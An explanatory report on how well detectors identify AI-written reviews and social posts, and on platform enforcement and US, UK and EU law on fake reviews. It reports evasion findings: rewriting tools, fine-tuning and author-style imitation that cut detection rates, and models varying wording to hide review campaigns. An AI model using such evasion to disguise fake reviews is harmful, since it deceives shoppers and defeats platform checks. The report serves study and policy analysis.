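For *AiGen-FoodReview*, Gambetti and Han (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write about 10,000 restaurant reviews based on real Yelp reviews. The average perplexity (lower means more predictable text) was 38 for GPT-4-Turbo's reviews and 56 for the real ones. But perplexity among the real reviews had a standard deviation of 41, so many of them must have been just as predictable as GPT-4-Turbo's.

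Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity also makes a famous text such as the Declaration of Independence look machine-written, because language models were trained on it and can predict it. A perplexity-based detector also works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. Outsiders can calculate these for an open model, but for GPT-4 they have to substitute another model's.

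### Learning from examples

Other detectors are classifiers trained on labeled human and machine texts. Emi and Spero, who work for the detection company Pangram, describe how they built theirs. From about 28 million human documents dated 2021 or earlier, they took some to train a first classifier, along with AI texts on matching subjects. They then ran it on the remaining human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They had language models write a counterpart to each of these, and trained the classifier again with the flagged documents and their counterparts. This concentrates the training on difficult cases, because most examples are so easy that adding more of them at random soon stops helping.

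A trained classifier can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 was 77% accurate on GPT-3's restaurant reviews, but on GPT-4-Turbo's it was only 45% accurate and caught 3.5% of the fakes. A classifier that Gambetti and Han trained on GPT-4-Turbo's reviews was 99.7% accurate, but all those reviews came from one standard request, so the result may not hold for fakes from more varied requests.

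### Four detectors on Amazon and restaurant reviews

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and OpenAI's free RoBERTa-based detector for GPT-2. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a passage of similar length on the same topic as each human one.

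The table shows the results for reviews. The ranges cover the four models that wrote them.

| Detector | Real Amazon reviews wrongly flagged | AI Amazon reviews missed | Real restaurant reviews wrongly flagged | AI restaurant reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1.0% | 2–7% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31% | 26–51% | 52% | 17–33% |

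Jabarian and Imas repeated the test with GPT-3.5, but put the results in an appendix because the model was outdated. Pangram and OriginalityAI both had an AUC of 1.000 on Amazon and restaurant reviews, so they rated nearly every GPT-3.5 review as more likely to be model-written than any human one. GPTZero scored 0.980 on both kinds of review, and the free detector scored 0.558 and 0.520, little better than guessing. Good commercial detectors can recognize GPT-3.5's reviews almost perfectly, at least when nobody has tried to disguise them.

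The error rates in the table show the detectors at their best, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts on which they reported the errors. They chose the thresholds themselves because the companies don't disclose their own through the services the researchers used. For Pangram, an Amazon review counted as AI-written if it scored above about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

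A platform that used a threshold of 0.5 would probably miss more model-written reviews. Pangram's average score was only 0.80 higher for Gemini's restaurant reviews than for real ones. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, about a fifth of Gemini's reviews scored near 0. But Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at the 0.5 threshold.

The sample is also small. A false positive rate of 0.5% on 200 Amazon reviews means one mistake, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%.

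### Reviews of under 50 words

The Amazon reviews in this test averaged 80 words and the restaurant reviews 133. Many customers write less. The Nottingham team's sample of Amazon reviews averaged 30 words.

Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the real Amazon reviews and missed up to 1.5% of the AI-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. For restaurant reviews, it wrongly flagged 2.5% and missed up to 6.7%. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of both kinds, and missed up to 13% of the AI-written Amazon reviews and 20% of the AI-written restaurant reviews. OriginalityAI did not score some of the passages, so the researchers left it out. These rates are rough because, judging from the percentages, only about 67 Amazon reviews and 30 restaurant reviews were this short.

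The researchers also ran the AI texts through a commercial tool that rewrites them to evade detection. GPTZero then missed 56% to 68% of the reviews, depending on the model and the type of review, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

### Why detectors did worse in 2024

Kovács used Copyleaks, a detector that Jabarian and Imas did not test. It may have been especially weak at recognizing text by GPT-4, as some of its competitors were. In early 2024, Emi and Spero compared Pangram with GPTZero and OriginalityAI on 1,976 documents, including reviews. Both of Pangram's competitors did much worse on text by GPT-4 than on text by other models. Pangram had an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Copyleaks's failure.

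The instructions also differed. Kovács asked GPT-4 for short reviews with typos and other human quirks, while Jabarian and Imas simply asked for clear, human-like writing and used newer models. The two tests have no detectors or reviews in common, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

The research group Epoch AI came closer to isolating the effect of the instructions in a 2026 test. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from basic requests and another 297 on the same topics in the style of particular authors. Each was about 500 words long. Epoch AI compared these with 495 human passages from before ChatGPT's release, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

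| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Style imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| OriginalityAI | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% |

The detectors missed an average of 13% of the imitations, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. They missed the most in scientific writing, at 24% to 29%. For blog posts, the genre closest to reviews, miss rates ranged from 4% for Pangram to 19% for OriginalityAI.

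Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. If it had counted those verdicts as catches, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%. The test did not include reviews, which are usually much shorter. It showed that changing the instructions can clearly affect detection even when the models and detectors stay the same.

### Asking a chat model

In the Nottingham test of 2025, chat models were poor judges of Amazon reviews, but the latest models are far better at recognizing machine text in general. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models who had worded various documents. On a sample of 860, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

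Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts in a larger collection of about 36,000 documents. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result hardly favors the company, since it suggests that customers could use a general-purpose model instead. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with Pangram's standard price of $376.

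The documents averaged 751 words and included essays, news, fiction and academic peer reviews, but no product reviews. The finding doesn't show that chat models can now tell whether a model wrote a 30-word Amazon review. Still, the finding makes the Nottingham results a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Tweets from 2020 to 2026

Tweets are short too, and research on detecting machine-written ones began with models much weaker than GPT-3.5. For *TweepFake* (2020), Fagni, Falchi and colleagues collected 25,572 tweets, half by 23 bots and half by the 17 people the bots imitated. The bots were real Twitter accounts whose profiles or related web pages described them as automated, so the labels are fairly reliable. The best of 13 detectors, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, was 90% accurate. The detectors generally recognized tweets from older kinds of text generator well but GPT-2's poorly.

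Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested newer models on 11 divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit. Their 11,000 human tweets dated from before March 2022. They had GPT-4o and three other models write tweets on the same topics, then fine-tuned each model on ordinary tweets and repeated the exercise. This table shows the accuracy for GPT-4o's tweets, where guessing would give 50%:

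| Judge | Original GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets by the same version | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The original GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people did and used far more emojis. After fine-tuning, both differences nearly disappeared.

The 71.6% is also optimistic, because a platform would rarely have training examples from a propagandist's private model. RoBERTa's accuracy on the fine-tuned version's tweets fell to 50.5% when it was trained on tweets by the original GPT-4o instead. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model, so even a small operation could afford it.

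Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about detection in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of real users. A BERT classifier trained on each model's replies was at least 85% accurate at first, and still 70% to 80% accurate after the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more human. Replies on X were the hardest to recognize. Even the improved replies differed from human ones in emotional tone, and those that were harder to detect tended to be less similar in meaning to what the real user had written.

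The two studies' results on fine-tuning differ. Fine-tuning made some of the models in Pagan and colleagues' study easier to detect, but those models already had examples of the user's writing, so they had less to gain from it. Most of them were also much smaller than the largest models. Detection rates are similar when the classifier has trained on text from the same source: 72% to 86% for Dawkins and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and 70% to 80% for Pagan and colleagues' improved replies.

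Results on a real botnet suggest that detection is much harder without such training. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on new posts from its own dataset, but only 0.71 on posts linked to the fox8 network, which probably used GPT-3.5. Two methods based on word probabilities scored about 0.55, barely above chance. Some of fox8's posts may not have come from a model, which would lower any detector's score.

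Detectors get near-perfect results on GPT-3.5's reviews but not on its tweets. According to *CrisisFake* (2026), social-media posts are harder for detectors than many of the texts in standard tests.

### How many flags are wrong

A detector's false positive rate matters a great deal when most reviews are human. Suppose that a platform checks 100,000 reviews, of which 3% are model-written, and that the detector misses 2% of those. It catches 2,940 of the 3,000 model-written reviews. The number of false accusations depends on how often it flags the other 97,000:

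| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written reviews flagged | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Human reviews flagged | 970 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 25% | 3% |

With GPTZero's rate of 2.4% on Amazon reviews, about 44% of the flags would be wrong.

Jabarian and Imas's 200 Amazon reviews are too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. A platform would have to test about 3,000 human-written reviews without a single false alarm to be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.1%. It could use reviews from before 2020, though a detector may make different errors on more recent ones.

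Jabarian and Imas recommend that organizations decide what false positive rate they can accept before comparing how much AI text each detector misses. With a limit of 0.5% across all six genres, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the texts by each model, while OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing. Its scores are nearly all at the top or bottom of its scale, so changing the threshold hardly affected its false positive rate of 0.7%.

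### Pangram's estimate for Amazon

The 3% in the example is close to an estimate by Pangram itself. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) ran the company's detector on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products, and it flagged 909 with high confidence. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits if people think the problem is serious. Spero also doesn't give an error rate for these reviews.

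As with the Yelp scan, this figure needs correcting for false alarms. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human reviews, as in Jabarian and Imas's test, the true share would be about 2.6%. If it wrongly flagged 1.9%, as it did with very short Amazon reviews, the share would be about 1.2%. Spero counted only high-confidence flags, which probably kept false alarms lower than that. Still, these percentages come from a detector, and nobody has independently established how much of the text AI wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes the same argument about other percentages from Pangram.

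Detectors can also disagree far more on real-world text than their test scores suggest. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero agreed on about 490 of the articles labeled human but only 392 of those labeled AI-written, and nobody knows which detector was right about the rest.

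Of the Amazon reviews that Pangram flagged, 93% had the "Verified Purchase" badge. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust, but acknowledges that many of these reviewers may have bought the product and used AI to describe it. Five-star ratings were more common among flagged reviews (74%) than among the others (59%), which would fit either sellers praising their own products or satisfied customers who wanted help with the writing. Knight and colleagues found no such difference in the reviews that ZeroGPT flagged.

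### Whether the reviewer was there

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would miss fakes by paid human writers.

It is also unclear how much AI editing makes a review AI-written. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as having AI wording if a model had edited it at all, and in one set the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. A review could therefore be classified differently under the two definitions if the customer wrote it and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

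Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas, including the events it describes. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 97% of the time. Knowing that a person supplied the ideas doesn't establish that a review is honest, because a guest describing a real stay and a hotel owner inventing one can both supply the events and leave the wording to a model.

If the details of a review are plausible, no analysis of the text can show whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel or used the product. Checking that requires outside evidence, such as a booking or an order.

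## What platforms and laws do about fake reviews and automated posts

An order record shows that a reviewer bought the product, but not whether the seller refunded the price. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines Amazon sellers who recruit real customers, ask for five-star reviews and refund the price. These reviews carry Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge because the reviewers did buy the product. A language model can write the text of a fake review, but it can't supply the purchase or a believable account, and platforms also check purchases and accounts for fraud.

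### Real buyers, paid reviews

The sellers recruited in private Facebook groups. From March to October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon appeared.

A seller posted a photo of the product and then dealt with each recruit by private message. The recruit searched Amazon for certain keywords, because Amazon might have noticed if they had followed a link. After buying the product and posting a five-star review, the recruit got a refund through PayPal. Sellers wanted Americans who had reviewed products before, and encouraged long reviews with photos. For about 15% of products, they also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

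Sherry He and colleagues followed roughly 1,500 products whose sellers recruited people to buy them and post fake reviews. When recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, though some of the extra buyers were the recruits themselves. The researchers also examined a short period when Amazon sharply changed its policy on deleting reviews, and concluded that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped recruiting, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

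Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for products that the researchers had not seen in the groups. But it was slow to do so, as half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Deleted reviews were about as likely to have the badge as the others.

### What a model makes cheaper

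The average product in the study sold for $33. Suppose it costs the seller $10 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps $5 of the price (both figures are invented). The seller receives $28 from the sale, refunds the buyer $33 and gives away a $10 product, so the review costs $15. GPT-4 wrote hotel reviews for Ignat and colleagues at up to three cents each, but even free text would hardly lower the $15 cost. Most of these sellers don't pay separately for the writing, because the recruited buyer writes the review in return for the free product.

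Yelp, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot let people post a review without proving that they bought anything. Writing is therefore a larger part of the work of faking a review there than on sites that require proof of purchase, and a model could do most of it. The fraudster still needs accounts that last. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes specialized websites that coordinate people or bots to post fake reviews, so a business can buy that part of the work too.

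Models may help people who post fake reviews more by removing evidence than by saving money. A person who writes 50 reviews tends to repeat phrases, which a platform can search for. A model can write 50 different texts in different tones if the user varies the request. The timing of the posts and the links between the accounts may then be the only signs that the reviews are fake.

AI-written text probably weakens text-based detection less for recruited reviews. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Hollenbeck explains that many methods that analyze text don't work well because paid reviewers have a financial reason to write something that gets past Amazon's filter. That was already a problem when people did all the writing.

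He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used shared reviewers rather than review text to look for sellers who buy fake reviews. These sellers recruit from the same pool of people, so their products share reviewers unusually often. Better writing doesn't hide this pattern. A seller could avoid it by finding recruits who work for nobody else, but they would be harder to find and probably more expensive.

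### What the platforms report

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Yelp has also published figures for 2025. Tripadvisor publishes a report every two years, and its latest (2025) covers 2024. Amazon gives a total for 2024 but not the number of reviews submitted.

| Platform and year | What the company counted | Number | Share of reviews submitted |
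|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | Fake reviews removed | 7.8 million | 11% |
| Yelp, 2025 | Suspected AI-written reviews filtered out | Nearly 500,000 | About 2% |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | Fraudulent reviews stopped or removed | 2.7 million | About 9% |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | AI-written reviews removed | 214,000 | 0.7% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Suspected fake reviews blocked | Over 275 million | – |

For 2025, Amazon gives only "hundreds of millions" in Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience*.

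The companies report these figures themselves, and each decides what to count. None of the figures measures how many fakes got through or how many honest reviews the company removed by mistake. A higher total could mean more fraud, better detection or a stricter rule. For example, Yelp closed 1.3 million accounts in 2025, 138% more than in 2024, but about two thirds of those closures involved fake phone numbers for airline support. It closed fewer than 2,000 accounts for trading reviews or similar activity.

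On Tripadvisor, 54% of the fake reviews came from an old kind of fraud, in which owners, employees and other people connected with a business write reviews to boost its rating. Tripadvisor linked another 360,000 removed reviews to businesses that reward staff for positive reviews. A language model could help with either scheme, but people can carry out both without one.

### Signals other than the text

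Amazon's software checks links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, among thousands of other data points. Yelp's software uses hundreds of signals to decide which reviews to recommend. In 2025 it recommended about 70% of the roughly 22 million reviews Yelp received. Yelp also put 363 alerts on business pages after finding many suspicious positive reviews from one network address, or reviews by people who might belong to a group that trades reviews.

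Review platforms also act against fake reviews outside their own sites. Yelp's staff join online groups where people buy and sell reviews. In 2025 they found more than 1,100 suspicious groups, posts or individuals and sent over 1,020 reports to platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, which acted on 60% of them. Amazon took legal action against 115 review brokers in two years, and more than 40 brokers and related websites stopped selling reviews as a result of its 2024 cases. A lawsuit against a broker can stop fake reviews by many writers, whether or not they use a language model.

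At Trustpilot, software accounted for 91% of removals, and more than 200 specialists handle the harder cases. The company also had 10,338 consumer warnings active in 2025, some of them on the profiles of businesses that repeatedly broke its rules. A warning probably hurts a business more than losing a few reviews. By contrast, He and colleagues saw no sign that products dropped in Amazon's search results when the company deleted their fake reviews.

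Outside researchers can check some of the results. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public Amazon data to look for coordinated recruiting. Their method found 92.2% of the reviewers they knew from other evidence had been recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products advertised in the Facebook groups.

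The method placed about one in eight verified five-star Amazon reviews from 2023 in a pattern that strongly suggests the reviewers were recruited. The share among all five-star reviews was nearly one in five, so unverified reviews must fit such patterns more often than verified ones. The verified badge is therefore still somewhat informative, but much less than shoppers might assume.

The estimate is uncertain because the 92.2% doesn't measure how many ordinary customers the method wrongly flags, and the 100 most suspicious bursts are the easiest cases. But even if the true share is only half as large, Amazon publishes a great many paid reviews in addition to the hundreds of millions it blocks.

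### Rules on AI-written reviews and posts

Yelp prohibits reviewers from using outside AI tools to write their reviews, even about a real experience. Tripadvisor removes reviews that it identifies as AI-written. Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, said this helps users avoid a "sea of sameness", a reason that has little to do with fraud.

The two companies' counts therefore probably include honest AI-written reviews, as well as human-written ones that a detector wrongly flagged. If Yelp's software wrongly flagged 0.5% of 22 million reviews, about 110,000 of the nearly 500,000 reviews in its count would be errors.

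A ban on AI-written reviews is simpler to enforce than a rule about honesty, because Yelp doesn't have to determine whether the visit happened. But it sometimes burdens the wrong people. A guest who asks a chatbot to tidy up a true story breaks the rule, and is probably easier to catch than a restaurant owner who has the chatbot write a fake review in the style of a careless customer.

Large social networks have written their AI labeling rules mostly for images, video and audio. Meta's 2024 policy requires people to label realistic AI-made video and audio, and TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-made images, video and audio. Neither rule covers ordinary written posts. Since 2020, X's developer policy has required automated accounts to state what they are and who is responsible for them. Operators who want to deceive people will ignore this requirement, as the operators of the fox8 network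 did, and it doesn't apply to someone who pastes ChatGPT's text into a post by hand.

Since 2019, California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law is unusual because it concerns the account and its purpose, regardless of how well the text is written. Enforcing it requires finding the operator, who may be in another country.

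### The American rule

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has barred businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent a customer's experience. The FTC gave AI-generated reviews as an example when it announced the rule, but the same standard applies to reviews written by humans. A customer who has ChatGPT describe a real hotel stay accurately does not break the rule.

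Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* lists other practices the rule covers. A business may not make a reward depend on a positive review, suppress negative reviews or let insiders review it without saying who they are. It also may not buy or sell fake signs of social-media influence, such as followers or views generated by a bot. This last ban covers automated accounts only when someone buys or sells the numbers they produce.

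The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. If a court counted each review as a violation, 100 fake reviews could cost a business up to $5.3 million.

By December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of its consumer review rule in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The alleged violation concerned testimonials by people who did not disclose that they worked for the company. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten businesses. The template for the letters gives the example of an employer that pays staff to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

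LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports that a settlement with TruHeight followed in 2026. In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians. They seek civil penalties under the rule and other relief. Most of this conduct could have happened before language models existed, and a fake testimonial can break the rule even if a person wrote it.

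### Britain and the European Union

Since April 2025, the United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned businesses from posting or commissioning fake reviews and from hiding that they paid for a review. The act defines a fake review as one that is presented as a person's genuine experience but isn't, which covers AI-written fakes without a separate rule. Companies that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. Shopping sites are therefore responsible for their checks, whereas the American rule is mainly aimed at the businesses behind the reviews.

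The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first examined more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Google and Amazon also made formal commitments to the CMA in 2025, after investigations under older law.

On March 27, 2026, the CMA opened its first formal cases on fake reviews under the new act, against five businesses including the funeral company Dignity and the food company Pasta Evangelists. The CMA is looking into whether Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star ones, according to BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*. The CMA had not concluded that any of the five had broken the law when it announced the cases in *Fake and misleading reviews*. The maximum fine is 10% of a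 company's worldwide turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*.

The European Union has banned fake reviews under its consumer law since May 2022. Businesses may not post or commission them, and may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. Site owners must also tell consumers whether and how they check. National authorities enforce these rules. Business Quarter reports that Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputed the findings and said it would appeal.

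Under the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. These rules are poorly suited to fake reviews because the marking duty doesn't apply to the person who posts a review. The mark may also be lost when someone copies or rewords the text, and a 30-word review leaves little room for a statistical pattern in word choice that could serve as the mark.

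Under the act, organizations that publish AI-written text must tell readers that AI wrote it only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This could apply to a political article on a site such as DC Weekly, but probably not to a humidifier review. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as an ordinary hotel guest writing a review.

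The act also requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This could cover a bot that argues with users on a forum, but not a person who posts a model's replies by hand. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these transparency duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add the machine-readable marks. For a fake hotel review, the older consumer law matters much more than either duty because it bans the deception itself.

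### The Rytr case

These rules mainly concern businesses that post fake reviews and sites that publish them. In September 2024, the FTC tried to go further by acting against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. One of the tool's functions produced reviews and testimonials from very little input. According to the complaint, it added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. Anyone who posted such a text would almost certainly be posting something false.

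The FTC also cited Rytr's records of one user who had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. But it did not allege in its complaint that any review written with Rytr had appeared online.

The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the tool was an unfair practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people write fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the resulting order banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. The commissioners approved the order in December 2024, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

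Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and on December 22 the FTC canceled the Rytr order with the company's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why the two remaining commissioners thought the original complaint had failed. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations:

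- It supplies the deceptive marketing material itself. The FTC found no allegation that Rytr had done this, only that customers might have used its tool to do so.
- Its product is inherently deceptive. The complaint itself acknowledged that an honest customer could use Rytr for a first draft.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint showed that some users had generated huge numbers of reviews, but did not allege that Rytr knew what they did with them.

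The claim of unfairness failed for similar reasons. A practice is unfair under American law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that harm. The commissioners found no adequate evidence of harm in the complaint, and thought it gave no evidence for discounting the tool's benefits.

### Should toolmakers be liable?

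Ferguson's dissent compared Rytr with makers of pencils, paper and computers, products that people can also use to produce false advertisements. The FTC had objected that Rytr's tool invented details of customers' experiences and that the company had a record of one user generating 83,000 reviews of moving companies. The comparison leaves out both objections, neither of which applies to a pencil maker. An honest customer would also find such a tool less useful, because they would have to replace the invented details.

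There is also a practical case for holding toolmakers liable, since a toolmaker is one company with an address and records of its users, while fraudsters can hide behind many accounts. The company could design its tool to ask the user for the facts, refuse to add any others, and limit how many reviews one account can generate. These measures would not hinder someone who wants help describing a single hotel stay.

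But these measures would do less against a determined fraudster, who can type in invented facts. A provider can't tell from the text whether the stay took place. If the law expected providers to find out, they might have to inspect what all their customers write and ask for receipts, and much of that burden would fall on honest users.

The original order was also narrow. It did not stop Rytr from offering a general writing service, and anyone who lost access to the review function could have used ChatGPT instead. The ban would therefore have inconvenienced honest customers little and probably prevented little fraud. Extending liability to every general-purpose model that can write a review would cover these alternatives, but it would burden legitimate users much more.

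The most serious weakness in the case against Rytr is the lack of evidence that anyone published the 83,000 reviews. The reviews are strong grounds for suspicion, and investigators could have searched review sites for their wording. Finding the reviews there would have shown deception rather than just the possibility of it, though the FTC would still have had to show that Rytr knew or should have known about it.

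The FTC had more direct evidence in its case against Sitejabber, which provided review tools to other companies. It accused Sitejabber of asking shoppers for ratings before they had received their orders, and of giving clients tools to publish those ratings as product reviews. Sitejabber had collected the misleading ratings itself, so the FTC did not have to guess what its clients might do.

British law is broader on paper, because the 2024 act also bans offering businesses services that facilitate fake reviews. The ban clearly covers a broker who recruits reviewers, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI tool with some honest uses. None of the CMA's known suspicions about Dignity or Pasta Evangelists would settle that question.

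The FTC's 2025 reversal of its Rytr settlement may have reduced the immediate risk for toolmakers in the United States without making the law more predictable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* calls the original theory of liability ambitious, but warns that companies can rely less on settled cases if the FTC keeps undoing them. The 2025 order also leaves room for a better-supported case. A company that knows its customers are posting invented reviews and keeps supplying those customers could still be liable under the test the FTC applied to Rytr.
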